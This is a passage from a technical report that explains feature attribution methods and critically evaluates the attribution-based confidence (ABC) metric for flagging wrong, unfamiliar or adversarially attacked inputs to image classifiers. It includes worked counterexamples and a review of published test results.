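In practice, software computes the slope at a limited number of points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5% of the exact result, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. An engineer can use completeness to check the result by adding up the attributions, then use more points if the total is off. Each point needs its own gradient, so a camera network requires a lot of computation even if a graphics card handles many points at once.

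DeepLIFT, an older method, approximates integrated gradients in one backward pass. At each nonlinear unit, it replaces the slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input as the network's input goes from b to x. In the saturation example, the input to the max function goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5 and the attribution is again 1. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was usually close to integrated gradients, but not in recurrent networks that multiply signals. DeepLIFT can also give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

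### Shapley values and DeepSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features. Suppose the features arrive one at a time in random order, and each arrival changes the output. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change at its arrival, over all possible orders:

φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

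In this formula, n is the total number of features, |S| is the number of features in the set S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present.

For *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) asked 52 people to divide $5 among three men whose pay depended on the best score any of them got. The scores were 5, 4 and 0, for which the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The participants' answers were much closer to the Shapley values than to the results of the comparison methods. This supports Shapley values as a fair way to share credit, but applying them to a deep network raises further problems.

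A network cannot run with pixels missing, so v(S) needs a rule for filling the gaps. The number of feature sets also doubles with every added feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, and a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000.

DeepSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, is a faster approximation. It computes Shapley values for small parts of the network, such as a unit that outputs the largest of several signals, and combines them in a backward pass like DeepLIFT's. It assumes that the features are independent and the connections between parts are linear. The first assumption is false for real images, where neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

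Shapley values also satisfy completeness, but they can differ from the attributions that integrated gradients gives. One example is a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients assigns 1 to the first input and 0 to the second, because the first is smaller all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

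### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

Gradients often differ sharply between neighbouring pixels, which makes the maps look grainy. SmoothGrad computes a map M for each of N noisy copies of the picture and averages them:

SmoothGrad(x) = [M(x + g(1)) + … + M(x + g(N))] / N

Each g is Gaussian noise, typically with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). The map M can come from plain gradients, integrated gradients or another gradient method. The original paper, *SmoothGrad* (2017), leaves open why averaging makes the maps sharper.

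Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image network instead of on pixels. This layer contains a set of grids A(1) to A(K), each of which shows where the network has detected some pattern. The weight w(k) of a grid is the average gradient of the label's logit over that grid:

Grad-CAM = max(0, w(1) × A(1) + … + w(K) × A(K))

The resulting map is coarse because the grids have far fewer cells than the picture has pixels. It can show where a van is, but not exactly where the edge of its bumper is.

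### The choice of baseline input

Integrated gradients multiplies by x(i) − b(i), the difference between the input and the baseline, so any pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of zero. Suppose a car's network recognises an open manhole by its black disc. With a black baseline image, the disc gets no attribution, and all the attribution goes to the brighter road around it. A white baseline image would cause the same problem for white pixels, such as lane markings.

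Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline input that contains no signal and for which the output is near zero. A near-zero output is not enough because someone could alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions for an elephant picture would partly reflect the microscope. A black image meets both conditions for most image networks, and so can an image of random noise.

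Changing the baseline input can completely change the attributions, even when the network and the input stay the same. Sarpong and Commey use the function x(1) × x(2) with both inputs equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each input, but with (1, 0) it assigns 0 to the first and 1 to the second. They argue that both answers are correct because each compares the input with a different baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats every baseline as an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

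GradientSHAP reduces the dependence on a single choice by averaging over many baseline inputs drawn from the training data:

GradientSHAP(i) = average of (x(i) − b(i)) × ∂F/∂x(i) at b + α(x − b), over random b and α

The black disc would now get some attribution, since most training pictures are not black there. But this requires training data, which ABC otherwise doesn't need.

Attribution methods often disagree because they involve so many choices. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A confidence score based on attributions may therefore depend heavily on which method produced them.

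### Randomization tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random values, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that describes learned behaviour should change a great deal.

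Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test, but guided backpropagation, which sets negative slopes to zero on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no network.

In one integrated gradients map, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomized many layers. The ranking of pixels by absolute attribution also stayed similar. But when the researchers kept the signs of the attributions, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

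Multiplying by x(i) − b(i) helps explain this, because it copies the picture's structure into the map whatever the network does. ABC divides each attribution by the feature's value, which cancels this factor if the baseline is zero. The visual part of the criticism therefore applies less directly to ABC than to the maps that people look at.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorized more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Integrated gradients still produced maps that clearly showed a handwritten digit, and an analyst could have mistaken them for maps from a working network.

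Defenders of these methods reply that the test results depend on the network design and the task. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarizes a 2021 paper by Yona and Greenfeld that makes this argument. The layout of an image network favours edges and shapes even when its weights are random, so some combinations of method and task give plausible maps without any learning. So failing the test in one setting doesn't prove that a method ignores the weights in general. This argument is fair, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to judge a network from a plausible map.

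### Salience and information

A map can respond to a network's weights and still highlight the wrong things. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 9,600 photographs, with three versions of the training data. In the first, a translucent watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second it was on half of each, and in the third it was absent. The table gives the AUROC for telling the animals apart, for each kind of training data (rows) and test data (columns).

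| Training data | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row relied on the watermark, because they did much worse when it stopped being a clue. Those in the second row did equally well with and without it. If attributions showed what a network had learned to rely on, the watermark should have received much more attribution in the first row than in the second.

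A watermark received only slightly more attribution when it had been a clue in training than when it hadn't. Across five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average attribution when the watermark was there and about the average when it wasn't. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether it had been a clue in training explained at most 3%.

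Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers meant dark pixels. This left the pictures and the networks' accuracy essentially unchanged. But in the first two groups of networks, integrated gradients now gave the watermark less attribution than the same area without it. A baseline of zero means white instead of black under this coding, which probably explains part of the reversal in attribution.

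These results have several limitations. The researchers acknowledge that a network trained with watermarks on half the images of each animal may have to use the watermark's pixels to cancel its effect on the fur underneath. High attribution would then correctly describe the computation, even though the watermark doesn't indicate which animal is shown. The researchers also used absolute values, which discard the signs that had responded strongly in the randomization tests. They tested only one type of network, with each method at its default settings. Even so, the maps look nearly the same for a network that relies on a watermark and one that cancels it out, so they are a poor way to find which network has the flaw.

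### Measuring robustness

Another way to judge an attribution method is to check whether similar inputs get similar attributions. The usual test adds a little noise to a picture and compares the attribution maps before and after. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, point out that the noise can change the network's label for the picture. In one example, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the label on about half of the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it on 85%. A good map should change when the label does, so the test partly measures how easily noise changes the network's label.

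They proposed using only copies that the network itself treats as similar. For each picture they trained a small image generator to produce copies that keep the label and have a logit close to the original. The robustness score is the average distance between the attributions A for the original and for its copies, so lower is better:

robustness score = average of ‖A(x) − A(copy)‖

To test the new score, researchers trained one accurate and one inaccurate network on each of three datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. An older measure ranked integrated gradients last on the accurate CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the inaccurate one. The new score ranked the attribution methods in the same order on both networks for every dataset.

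A consistent ranking doesn't show that the top methods are right. A method that returned the same map for every picture would be perfectly robust but useless. Fidelity measures how well attributions predict the drop in output when sets of pixels are replaced with baseline values. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients had low robustness and higher fidelity. An attacker can also design an input that changes the map without changing the network's answer.

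### Bias from masked inputs

Fidelity tests are subject to missingness bias, and ABC may be too. A picture with blacked-out pixels is often unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because of the masking itself rather than the information it removed.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows the effect in a vision transformer that detects tumours in brain scans. Blacking out irrelevant patches of a scan switched the model's answer from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Masking consistently pushed the answers towards "healthy", so an attribution method that works by masking would wrongly score the irrelevant patches as evidence of a tumour.

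Shapley methods are exposed to this problem because they evaluate many partly masked inputs. Integrated gradients uses dimmed copies of the whole picture, which may be less strange to the network but can still be unfamiliar. The size of the mask also matters. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a picture with grey squares, the resulting map focused on the main subject only if the squares were large.

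Sridhar and colleagues found that a simple correction removes much of the bias. It leaves the network alone and transforms its logits z:

corrected logits = W × z + b

Here b is a list of constants, not a baseline input. The method sets W and b so that the corrected answer for a masked input matches the network's original answer for the unmasked one. Separate corrections for different amounts of masking worked better than a single one. On medical images, text and tables, the method consistently reduced the bias and often did better than retraining the network on masked inputs. It also improved the attributions from two masking methods on the brain scans. With many labels, though, W has many entries and can overfit.

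This correction might not suit ABC. The correction trains the model to give the same answer on the masked input as on the original, even when that answer is wrong, so it could raise conformance for wrong answers too. Anyone combining the two would need to check that ABC still separates errors from correct outputs.

### Poor explanations can still help detect errors

A confidence score computed from attributions can be useful even if the attribution map explains the network incorrectly, as long as the score tends to differ between right and wrong outputs. A map could highlight the wrong pixels in every picture and still produce such a score, provided that its attributions differed when the network was about to fail.

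The watermark experiment contains a hint of such a signal. For all five methods, networks that had never seen a watermark in training gave it more attribution than the other networks did. This is misleading as an explanation, since the watermark contains no information about the animal, but it could be a useful warning that a network is reacting strongly to something unfamiliar. The effect was modest for integrated gradients. Whether the training data had watermarks on half the pictures of each animal or on none explained 13% of the variation in the watermark's attribution. The experiment also compared different networks on the same pictures, while a confidence score has to compare different pictures on the same network.

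## How the attribution-based confidence metric is computed

ABC developed from a simpler test for adversarial examples, which the same research team published in March 2019 in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Jha and colleagues). Both methods use the idea that the wrong answer on an attacked picture tends to depend on a few pixels with high attribution. An ordinary picture of a van should keep its label when its high-attribution pixels are masked, because the network can still use the rest of the van.

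### The masking test

The test masks a growing share of the picture, starting with the pixels that have the highest attribution:

1. Compute the attribution of every pixel with integrated gradients.
2. Keep only the pixels with positive attribution, and sort them from highest to lowest.
3. Set a small fraction of them, from the top of the list, to the baseline input (black, for a picture) and run the network again.
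4. If the label is the same, mask a larger fraction and repeat. Stop when the label changes or no pixels are left on the list.

The result is the fraction at which the label changed, so a low value is a warning. To compare groups of pictures, the researchers calculated the share of each group that kept their labels at each fraction. This share was much higher for ordinary pictures than for attacked ones.

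The test is economical because it masks pixels in a fixed order and doesn't try every combination. Jha and colleagues justify this with a theorem: if masking some of the top pixels changes the label, masking all of them changes it too. The theorem assumes that a pixel with positive attribution always helps the current label when it returns to the picture. But the pixel may help a rival label even more. Suppose a network computes two logits from two features:

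van = x(1) + 1.1 × x(2) + 0.1

road sign = 1.5 × x(2)

When both features equal 1, the logits are 2.2 and 1.5, so the label is "van". Both features have positive attributions for "van", and x(2) has the higher one. The test therefore masks x(2) first, giving logits of 1.1 and 0, and then masks both features, giving 0.1 and 0. The label stays "van" both times, so the picture passes. However, masking only x(1) gives logits of 1.2 and 1.5, which changes the label to "road sign". A test that picks features at random could find this weakness.

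### The ABC algorithm

ABC picks features at random, with a preference for important ones. The algorithm of Jha and colleagues takes a trained network, an input with features x(1) to x(n), and a number of copies S. It uses a baseline input of all zeros and has five steps:

1. Compute the attribution A(j) of every feature.
2. Record the network's label for the input.
3. Divide each attribution by the feature's value, ignore the sign, and scale the results so that they add up to 1. This gives each feature a sampling probability P(j).
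4. Make S copies of the input, resetting features to the baseline with these probabilities.
5. Run the network on the copies and count how many keep the original label.

The formulas for steps 3 and 5 are:

P(j) = |A(j)/x(j)| / [|A(1)/x(1)| + … + |A(n)/x(n)|]

ABC = copies with the original label / S

The researchers borrow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 and System 2. They compare the network to System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and the sampling to a slower, deliberate check by System 2.

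The absolute values in step 3 are necessary. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Raj, 2020), a dissertation by one of ABC's inventors, prints the formula without them. Under that version, ratios of 2, −1 and 0.5 would give "probabilities" of 1.33, −0.67 and 0.33, which are impossible to sample from.

Step 1 of ABC uses integrated gradients, which requires the network's gradients. A buyer can't compute these if the supplier provides only a service that returns labels. Bloomfield and colleagues describe ABC as treating the network as a black box, but that description fits steps 4 and 5, which need only the network's answers, and not step 1.

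### A worked example

Suppose a network's output for one label is F = 2x(1) + x(2) + 0.1x(3), and the label stays the same as long as F is above 1.5. All three features equal 1, so F is 3.1. Because F is a weighted sum, integrated gradients gives attributions of exactly 2, 1 and 0.1. The table shows the effect of resetting one feature in a copy of the input.

| Reset feature | Attribution | Sampling probability | New value of F | Same label? |
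|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(1) | 2 | 0.65 | 1.1 | No |
| x(2) | 1 | 0.32 | 2.1 | Yes |
| x(3) | 0.1 | 0.03 | 3.0 | Yes |

With many copies, ABC is about 0.35, the combined probability of the two features that can change without affecting the label. If the algorithm chose each feature equally often, conformance would be 0.67. ABC is lower because the algorithm chooses the most important feature more often.

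An ABC of 0.35 means that an altered copy of the input has a 35% chance of keeping its label, not that the label has a 35% chance of being right. Bloomfield and colleagues write that ABC values can be compared between models because they correspond to probabilities, but the values also depend on the baseline input and the attribution method. Calibrating them would require held-out data, which ABC was meant to work without.

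If the same total of 3.1 comes from ten features contributing 0.31 each, resetting any one of them leaves F at 2.79, so every copy keeps its label and ABC is 1. This input is also more robust under the masking test, because its label changes after six of the ten features are masked, compared with one of three in the first example.

The algorithm never uses the correct label, so whether the network is right does not affect the score. If a network has learned to associate snow with road signs, it may label a snowy picture of a van "road sign" because of thousands of white pixels. ABC would still be high, because no small group of pixels determines the label.

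Bloomfield and colleagues also question whether ABC would detect an unfamiliar input in a region where the network's answer is stable, or one with the same label as the baseline input. For example, suppose a network labels an all-black baseline frame "clear road" and gives the same label to a dark picture that contains a pedestrian. Each reset makes the picture more like the all-black frame, so the label would probably stay the same and ABC would be high even though the network missed the pedestrian.

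### Why ABC samples

If each of n features can either stay the same or change to its baseline value, there are 2ⁿ possible copies, or 8 for three features. For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, the number of copies has more than 3,000 digits, so an engineer can only try a sample of them.

Sampling pixels uniformly would often miss the ones that matter. Suppose a label depends on 20 of 10,000 pixels, and one randomly chosen pixel is reset in each copy. A set of 100 copies would miss all 20 about 82% of the time, and conformance would then be a perfect 1. If those 20 pixels had 90% of the sampling probability, about 90 of the 100 copies would have one of them reset. Jha and colleagues note that other researchers avoid the problem by sampling in the network's smaller inner layers, but those methods need training data.

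The researchers call their approach importance sampling, a standard technique in statistics. Statisticians who sample some cases more often than others normally give those cases less weight afterwards, so that the result estimates what sampling all cases equally would have found. ABC omits this correction. With it, the first worked example would again give 0.67. ABC is therefore a separate measure that deliberately gives more weight to important features, not a quicker way to estimate ordinary conformance.

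The approach saves the most work when a few features have most of the attribution. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine learning conference that published the ABC paper, questioned whether this is true of photographs. The reviewer expected sparse attributions for handwritten digits, where most pixels are black, but thought that integrated gradients maps of ImageNet photographs did not look sparse. The published paper includes a plot in which a small share of ImageNet features have far higher attributions than the rest. An SRI abstract with almost the same title, *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Network*, relies on the narrower observation that attributions are concentrated in robust models, and a network on the market may not be robust.

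The concentration of attribution also varies between applications. *TEFL* (2022) uses attribution-based confidence (ABC) in software that divides a mobile network into separate virtual networks. It repeats the argument that changing features with low attribution would probably leave the label the same. In its data, however, about 60% of the features had high attribution scores. Sampling important features more often, as ABC does, therefore saves little work, because sampling uniformly would usually pick one anyway.

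### What the algorithm leaves open

Neither the ABC paper nor Raj's dissertation gives S, the number of copies used in the ABC experiments, although S determines how precise the score is. If the true conformance is 0.85, ABC will usually be between 0.78 and 0.92 with 100 copies, and between 0.83 and 0.87 with 1,000. Using 1,000 copies to score every picture from a camera that takes 30 a second would require 30,000 extra network runs a second.

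ABC might save time by stopping its sampling once conformance is clearly above or below the alarm threshold. Raj's dissertation describes a similar rule in an older method, SATYA, which recovers the correct labels of attacked pictures by sampling copies altered in random directions. SATYA can use up to 2,000 samples but stops as soon as the evidence clearly favours one label. For one network, about half of the attacked pictures needed no more than 200 samples. Most pictures still took up to four seconds on one graphics card, which is far too slow for driving.

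The ABC paper is also ambiguous about how many features to reset in each copy. One passage describes selecting a feature, which suggests one per copy. There would then be only n different copies, so if n is modest, an engineer could try them all and calculate ABC exactly. The algorithm can also be read as resetting each feature independently with its own probability, which is how Bloomfield and colleagues describe it. Since the probabilities add up to 1, a copy would then have one reset feature on average. If there are many features with small probabilities, about 37% of the copies would have no reset features and would automatically keep their label.

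Neither reading fits the paper's photographs well. In the yawl example, the researchers masked up to 4% of the pixels, or 3,600 pixels in a 300-by-300 picture. Resetting one or two pixels would rarely undo the effect of a patch that covers a quarter of the image, so the experiments probably made larger changes than the algorithm as written.

The number of features reset in each copy can decide the score. In the example with ten equal features, ABC is 1 if each copy has five reset features and 0 if each has six. Two engineers could both follow the paper and get opposite scores for the same picture, so anyone who reports an ABC value should also report the number of reset features and the number of copies.

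Step 3 is also undefined for black pixels when the baseline is black, because their value and attribution are both 0 and the ratio becomes zero divided by zero. It makes more sense to leave these pixels out than to replace the ratio with the average slope from integrated gradients, which is defined for them. Resetting a black pixel to black produces an identical copy of the image, which always keeps its label and so raises ABC.

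Many image networks take pixel values that have been shifted so that zero is medium grey and black is negative. Dividing the attributions by x(j) then gives the wrong sampling probabilities. Suppose F = x(1) + x(2), the baseline is black, with a value of −2 for both features, and the input is (0.1, 2). The attributions are 2.1 and 4, and dividing them by 0.1 and 2 gives 21 and 2. The first feature would get 91% of the sampling probability, although F is equally sensitive to both. Dividing by the distance from the baseline, x(j) − b(j), gives 1 for each feature, so both get the same probability.

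### Theorem 1 and the missing term

Jha and colleagues justify the ratio in step 3 with a theorem. It states that, close to the input, the output's sensitivity to feature j is approximately A(j)/x(j). Sensitivity here means the ordinary slope. The proof has three steps:

1. By completeness, when the input changes slightly, the change in the output equals the total change in the attributions.
2. The proof counts only the change in A(j) when x(j) changes. The sensitivity to x(j) is then the slope of A(j).
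3. With a baseline of zero, A(j) equals x(j) times m(j), where m(j) is the average slope of the output along the path from the baseline. The product rule of calculus gives the slope of A(j):

slope of A(j) = m(j) + x(j) × (rate of change of m(j) as x(j) changes)

The first term, m(j), is the ratio A(j)/x(j). The second term depends on the second derivative of the output, which describes how the slope changes. The researchers drop this term because they assume that the linear part of the attribution dominates.

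In a weighted sum the slopes never change, so the second term is zero and the theorem is exact. The theorem can fail badly when a feature is saturated. Another NeurIPS reviewer called it "suspicious" because integrated gradients can then give high importance to a feature whose slope is zero, which seems to contradict the theorem's claim that the ratio equals the slope.

The function used earlier to explain saturation, F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), shows how large the error can be. At x = 2 the attribution is 1, so the ratio is 0.5, but the true slope is 0. Above x = 1, the average slope from the baseline is 1/x, which falls at a rate of 0.25 at x = 2. The term the theorem drops is therefore 2 × (−0.25) = −0.5. This term accounts for the whole effect of saturation, and adding it to the ratio gives the true slope of 0.

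The researchers replied that they wanted to avoid that effect. The attribution of a saturated feature also levels off, so its slope is close to zero, and a method that sampled by this slope would rarely choose the feature. Treating the attribution as proportional to the feature's value makes the feature more likely to be chosen. This is a good practical reason, because resetting x from 2 to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. But it supports using the ratio to predict the effect of large changes, and the theorem is about small changes.

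After the reply, the reviewer accepted the product-rule step but still doubted that dropping the second term was justified. The reviewer also thought the method didn't need the theorem, because readers would accept that features with low importance are unlikely to change the output if the attribution method is good.

Step 2 of the proof also has a gap, because changing one feature can alter the attributions of the others. In the earlier example of x(1) × x(2), with a baseline of zero, each feature's attribution is half the product. At (1, 1) the ratio for x(1) is 0.5, while the true slope is 1. The second-derivative term is zero, so it can't explain the error. The missing 0.5 is the rate at which A(2) changes with x(1). Image networks often combine features in this way, for example when they recognise a wheel partly by the car body above it.

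### Is the estimate conservative?

Jha and colleagues describe ABC as a conservative estimate of conformance, meaning that any error should be on the low side. Bloomfield and colleagues specify that, if the attributions are accurate, ABC is conservative compared with changing every feature with equal probability. The first worked example is consistent with this: ABC is 0.35, compared with 0.67 when every feature is equally likely to change.

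However, the claim isn't true in general. The following counterexample is original to this report. Let F = 5x(1) + x(2), with an input of (0.1, 1) and a label that stays the same as long as F is above 0.8. F is 1.5, and the attributions are 0.5 for x(1) and 1 for x(2), which are exact because F is a weighted sum. Resetting x(1) lowers F to 1.0 and keeps the label, but resetting x(2) lowers F to 0.5 and changes it. The table compares three ways of choosing which feature to reset.

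| Sampling method | Probability of x(1) | Probability of x(2) | Conformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC (attribution divided by value) | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Equal chances | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Size of attribution | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

ABC gives the highest score of the three, so it overstates the network's stability. The output has a steep slope for x(1), which gives that feature a high sampling probability. But x(1) is already close to zero, so resetting it lowers the output by only 0.5. Resetting x(2) lowers the output by 1, but ABC rarely resets that feature.

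The cause is a mismatch between the theorem and the algorithm. The proof ignores higher-order terms because it assumes the copies are close to the input, but the algorithm resets features all the way to the baseline. For a white pixel and a black baseline, that is the largest change possible. The ratio is a suitable guide for changing every feature by the same small amount, but for fully resetting one feature in a weighted sum, the attribution itself is the right guide because it equals the amount the reset removes from the sum.

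This could matter for a camera at night, when many pixels are nearly black. Dividing by their small values can give these pixels high sampling probabilities, but resetting them to black hardly changes the picture. Many copies would then be almost identical to the original, and ABC would be high even if a few bright pixels, such as those of a cyclist's lamp, determined the label. Testing ABC on night-time pictures with both sampling rules would show how often this happens.

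Sampling by the size of the attribution isn't always conservative either, because some attributions are negative. Suppose F = 2x(1) + 2x(2) − 3x(3), all features equal 1, and the label depends on F being above 0. Resetting either of the first two features to 0 changes the label, but resetting the third raises F from 1 to 4 and leaves the label unchanged. The third feature has the largest absolute attribution, so the algorithm chooses it 43% of the time. Conformance is therefore 0.43, compared with 0.33 if every feature were equally likely to be chosen. ABC's own rule also gives 0.43, because every feature equals 1.

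The masking test avoids this problem by using only positive attributions. An engineer who wants a conservative version of ABC could also sample in proportion to the positive attributions, without dividing by the feature values. For a weighted sum with one reset per copy and a fixed threshold for the label, conformance would then be no higher than with equal chances. In the last two examples it would be 0.33 and 0. Real networks aren't weighted sums, so this version would still need testing on pictures with known answers.

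## Tests of the metric on unfamiliar and attacked images

The gaps in ABC's theory would matter less if the score reliably separated right answers from wrong ones. Jha and colleagues tested it in 2019 on two image datasets, MNIST, which contains small grey images of handwritten digits, and ImageNet. They show most results as curves with few exact values, so the size of many effects is unclear. Their earlier paper on the masking test gives more numbers.

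### Rotated digits, clothing and letters

The researchers first tested a network trained on upright MNIST digits with digits rotated by up to 50 degrees. Accuracy and ABC both fell as the angle grew. ABC was also lower than usual on a harder public dataset, in which digits can appear at any angle over a random black-and-white picture.

So ABC tracked accuracy across groups of images. Using it as an alarm is harder, because an alarm must pick out the wrong answers within a group. A score that was equally low for every heavily tilted digit would track accuracy across groups well, but it could not show which of those digits the network had misclassified.

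The second test used pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST and letters from notMNIST. The network can only answer with a digit, so it is wrong every time. ABC was above 0.85 for 70% of ordinary digits, 26% of the letters and 19% of the clothing. A threshold of 0.85 would reject most of the unfamiliar pictures, but also 30% of the digits. Networks usually get about 99% of MNIST digits right, so nearly all of the rejected digits were probably classified correctly.

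Jha and colleagues don't give an AUROC, but bounds on it can be calculated from the percentages. In 57% of random pairs of a digit and a clothing picture (0.70 × 0.81), the digit scores above 0.85 and the clothing does not, so the digit has the higher score. In 6% (0.30 × 0.19), the reverse is true. The AUROC for clothing was therefore between 0.57 and 0.94. The same calculation for letters gives a range of 0.52 to 0.92.

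Simpler scores do about as well as the top of that range. *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) also tested a digit network on FashionMNIST. The AUROC was 0.892 for the maximum softmax probability, 0.941 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.955 for a combination of several scores. The last figure is slightly higher than ABC could have achieved in its own test. The comparison is loose, because the networks may have differed and Kaur and colleagues used some unfamiliar pictures to set the weights of their combined score. Their main comparison omits ABC, although ABC's first author was on the team.

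On the same clothing test, FPR95 was 47% for the softmax score and 27% for the combined score. ABC's FPR95 must have been at least 19% and could have been much higher, because a threshold that accepts 95% of digits would have to be below 0.85.

Jha and colleagues repeated the clothing and letter tests with three attribution methods. DeepSHAP did slightly better than integrated gradients, which did better than plain gradients. This fits the earlier argument that the average slope along a path is a better guide to large changes than the slope at a single point. DeepSHAP's advantage may come from averaging over several baseline inputs, which one of the paper's reviewers had recommended. The researchers describe these differences only in words and curves.

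In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), Bloomfield and colleagues call the results on unfamiliar inputs "some evidence" and expect a runtime monitor would still need a separate guard to check whether the surroundings are familiar.

### Digital attacks

The masking test came first and has the more detailed results. Jha and colleagues attacked digits and ImageNet photographs with four methods: DeepFool, PGD, the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the slower Carlini-Wagner attack (CW). They then masked the pixels with the highest attribution. The table shows the share of images whose label changed.

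| Pictures | Digits, top 20% masked | Photographs, top 0.4% masked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19% | 33% |
| FGSM | 72% | 71% to 76% |
| PGD | 68% | 71% |
| DeepFool | 67% | 95% |
| CW | 53% | 97% |

Attacked pictures changed label far more often than ordinary ones in every row. But used as an alarm, the test would falsely flag a third of ordinary photographs. A smaller mask reduces the false alarms. With the top 0.1% masked, 18% of ordinary photographs changed label, and with the top 10% masked, 6% of digits did. A smaller mask would also catch fewer attacks. Some of the false alarms may come from missingness bias, since photographs with scattered black pixels are unlike the network's training images.

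DeepFool's pictures lie so close to the border between two labels that a small change can easily move them back, which makes the high figures for DeepFool on photographs less impressive. In the tests by Capelli and colleagues, the softmax score detected DeepFool pictures well but hardly detected PGD ones, so PGD is a better test of whether masking adds anything. Masking changed the labels of 71% of the PGD photographs and 33% of the ordinary ones, so it seems to detect something the softmax score misses.

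Neither 2019 paper reports a control experiment with randomly chosen pixels, so it is unclear how much of the difference depends on attribution. Attacked images might change label more often even when the mask ignores attribution, since Kalita and Singh's score detected PGD images without using attribution.

Jha and colleagues tested ABC on digits attacked with FGSM and PGD, and on ImageNet pictures attacked with all four methods. Scores were generally lower for attacked pictures than for ordinary ones. PGD reduced the network's accuracy on digits almost to zero. The paper gives no detection rate for any of the attacks.

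### Patches

An adversarial patch is a visible image that an attacker can print and stick on an object. It doesn't have to be made for a particular picture, so it is a more practical threat to a vehicle than changes to single pixels. Jha and colleagues added three patches to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ran the altered photographs through InceptionV3, an image classifier. The banana and toaster patches each covered 25% of the picture. The baseball patch, made with a method called LaVAN, was only 50 by 50 pixels.

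| Patch | Successful attacks out of 1,000 | Label changed after masking the top 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 347 | 99.7% |
| Toaster | 376 | 98.1% |
| Baseball | 747 | 99.2% |

These percentages mean that masking changed the label in all but 14 of the 1,470 successful attacks. Most of the high-attribution pixels were inside the patch, so the mask removed the part of the picture that caused the wrong answer. The test counts any change of label, so it doesn't show how often masking restored the correct one.

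In the same paper, masking 0.4% of attributions changed a smaller share of the labels, nearly 80%, when the researchers varied the patch size from 25% to 40% of the picture. They found smaller patches easier to detect, so the larger ones may explain the drop. A larger patch can spread its influence over more pixels, which leaves more of them unmasked. It is also easier for a person to notice and harder to fit on an object.

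The size of the mask is uncertain. A conference poster by Jha (2019), in *Self-Improving Cyber-Physical System*, shows both patch plots with an axis from 0% to 40% of top attributions, but the captions refer to 0.4%. The larger mask in the yawl example is 4% in the paper and 0.4% on the poster. If some of these values are fractions with a percent sign added by mistake, the real masks were up to 100 times larger. Attacked pictures would still differ from ordinary ones, but the claim that a tiny mask is enough would no longer hold.

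In the later ABC experiments, which used the same three kinds of patch, the score was low for most of the attacked pictures. Jha and colleagues again give only curves, without numerical values. Both papers used stored photographs, so they don't show how well the methods work when a moving camera films a printed patch at an angle in changing light.

### What the evaluation left out

The largest gap is that neither paper reports an AUROC for wrong answers on hard but familiar pictures, which a car's network will receive far more often than deliberately attacked ones. A NeurIPS reviewer of Jha and colleagues' paper asked for this figure, or for the gain in accuracy when the network abstains by withholding its least confident answers. The researchers responded with a plot of accuracy after abstention on the rotated digits with backgrounds, but the published paper contains neither the plot nor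 an AUROC.

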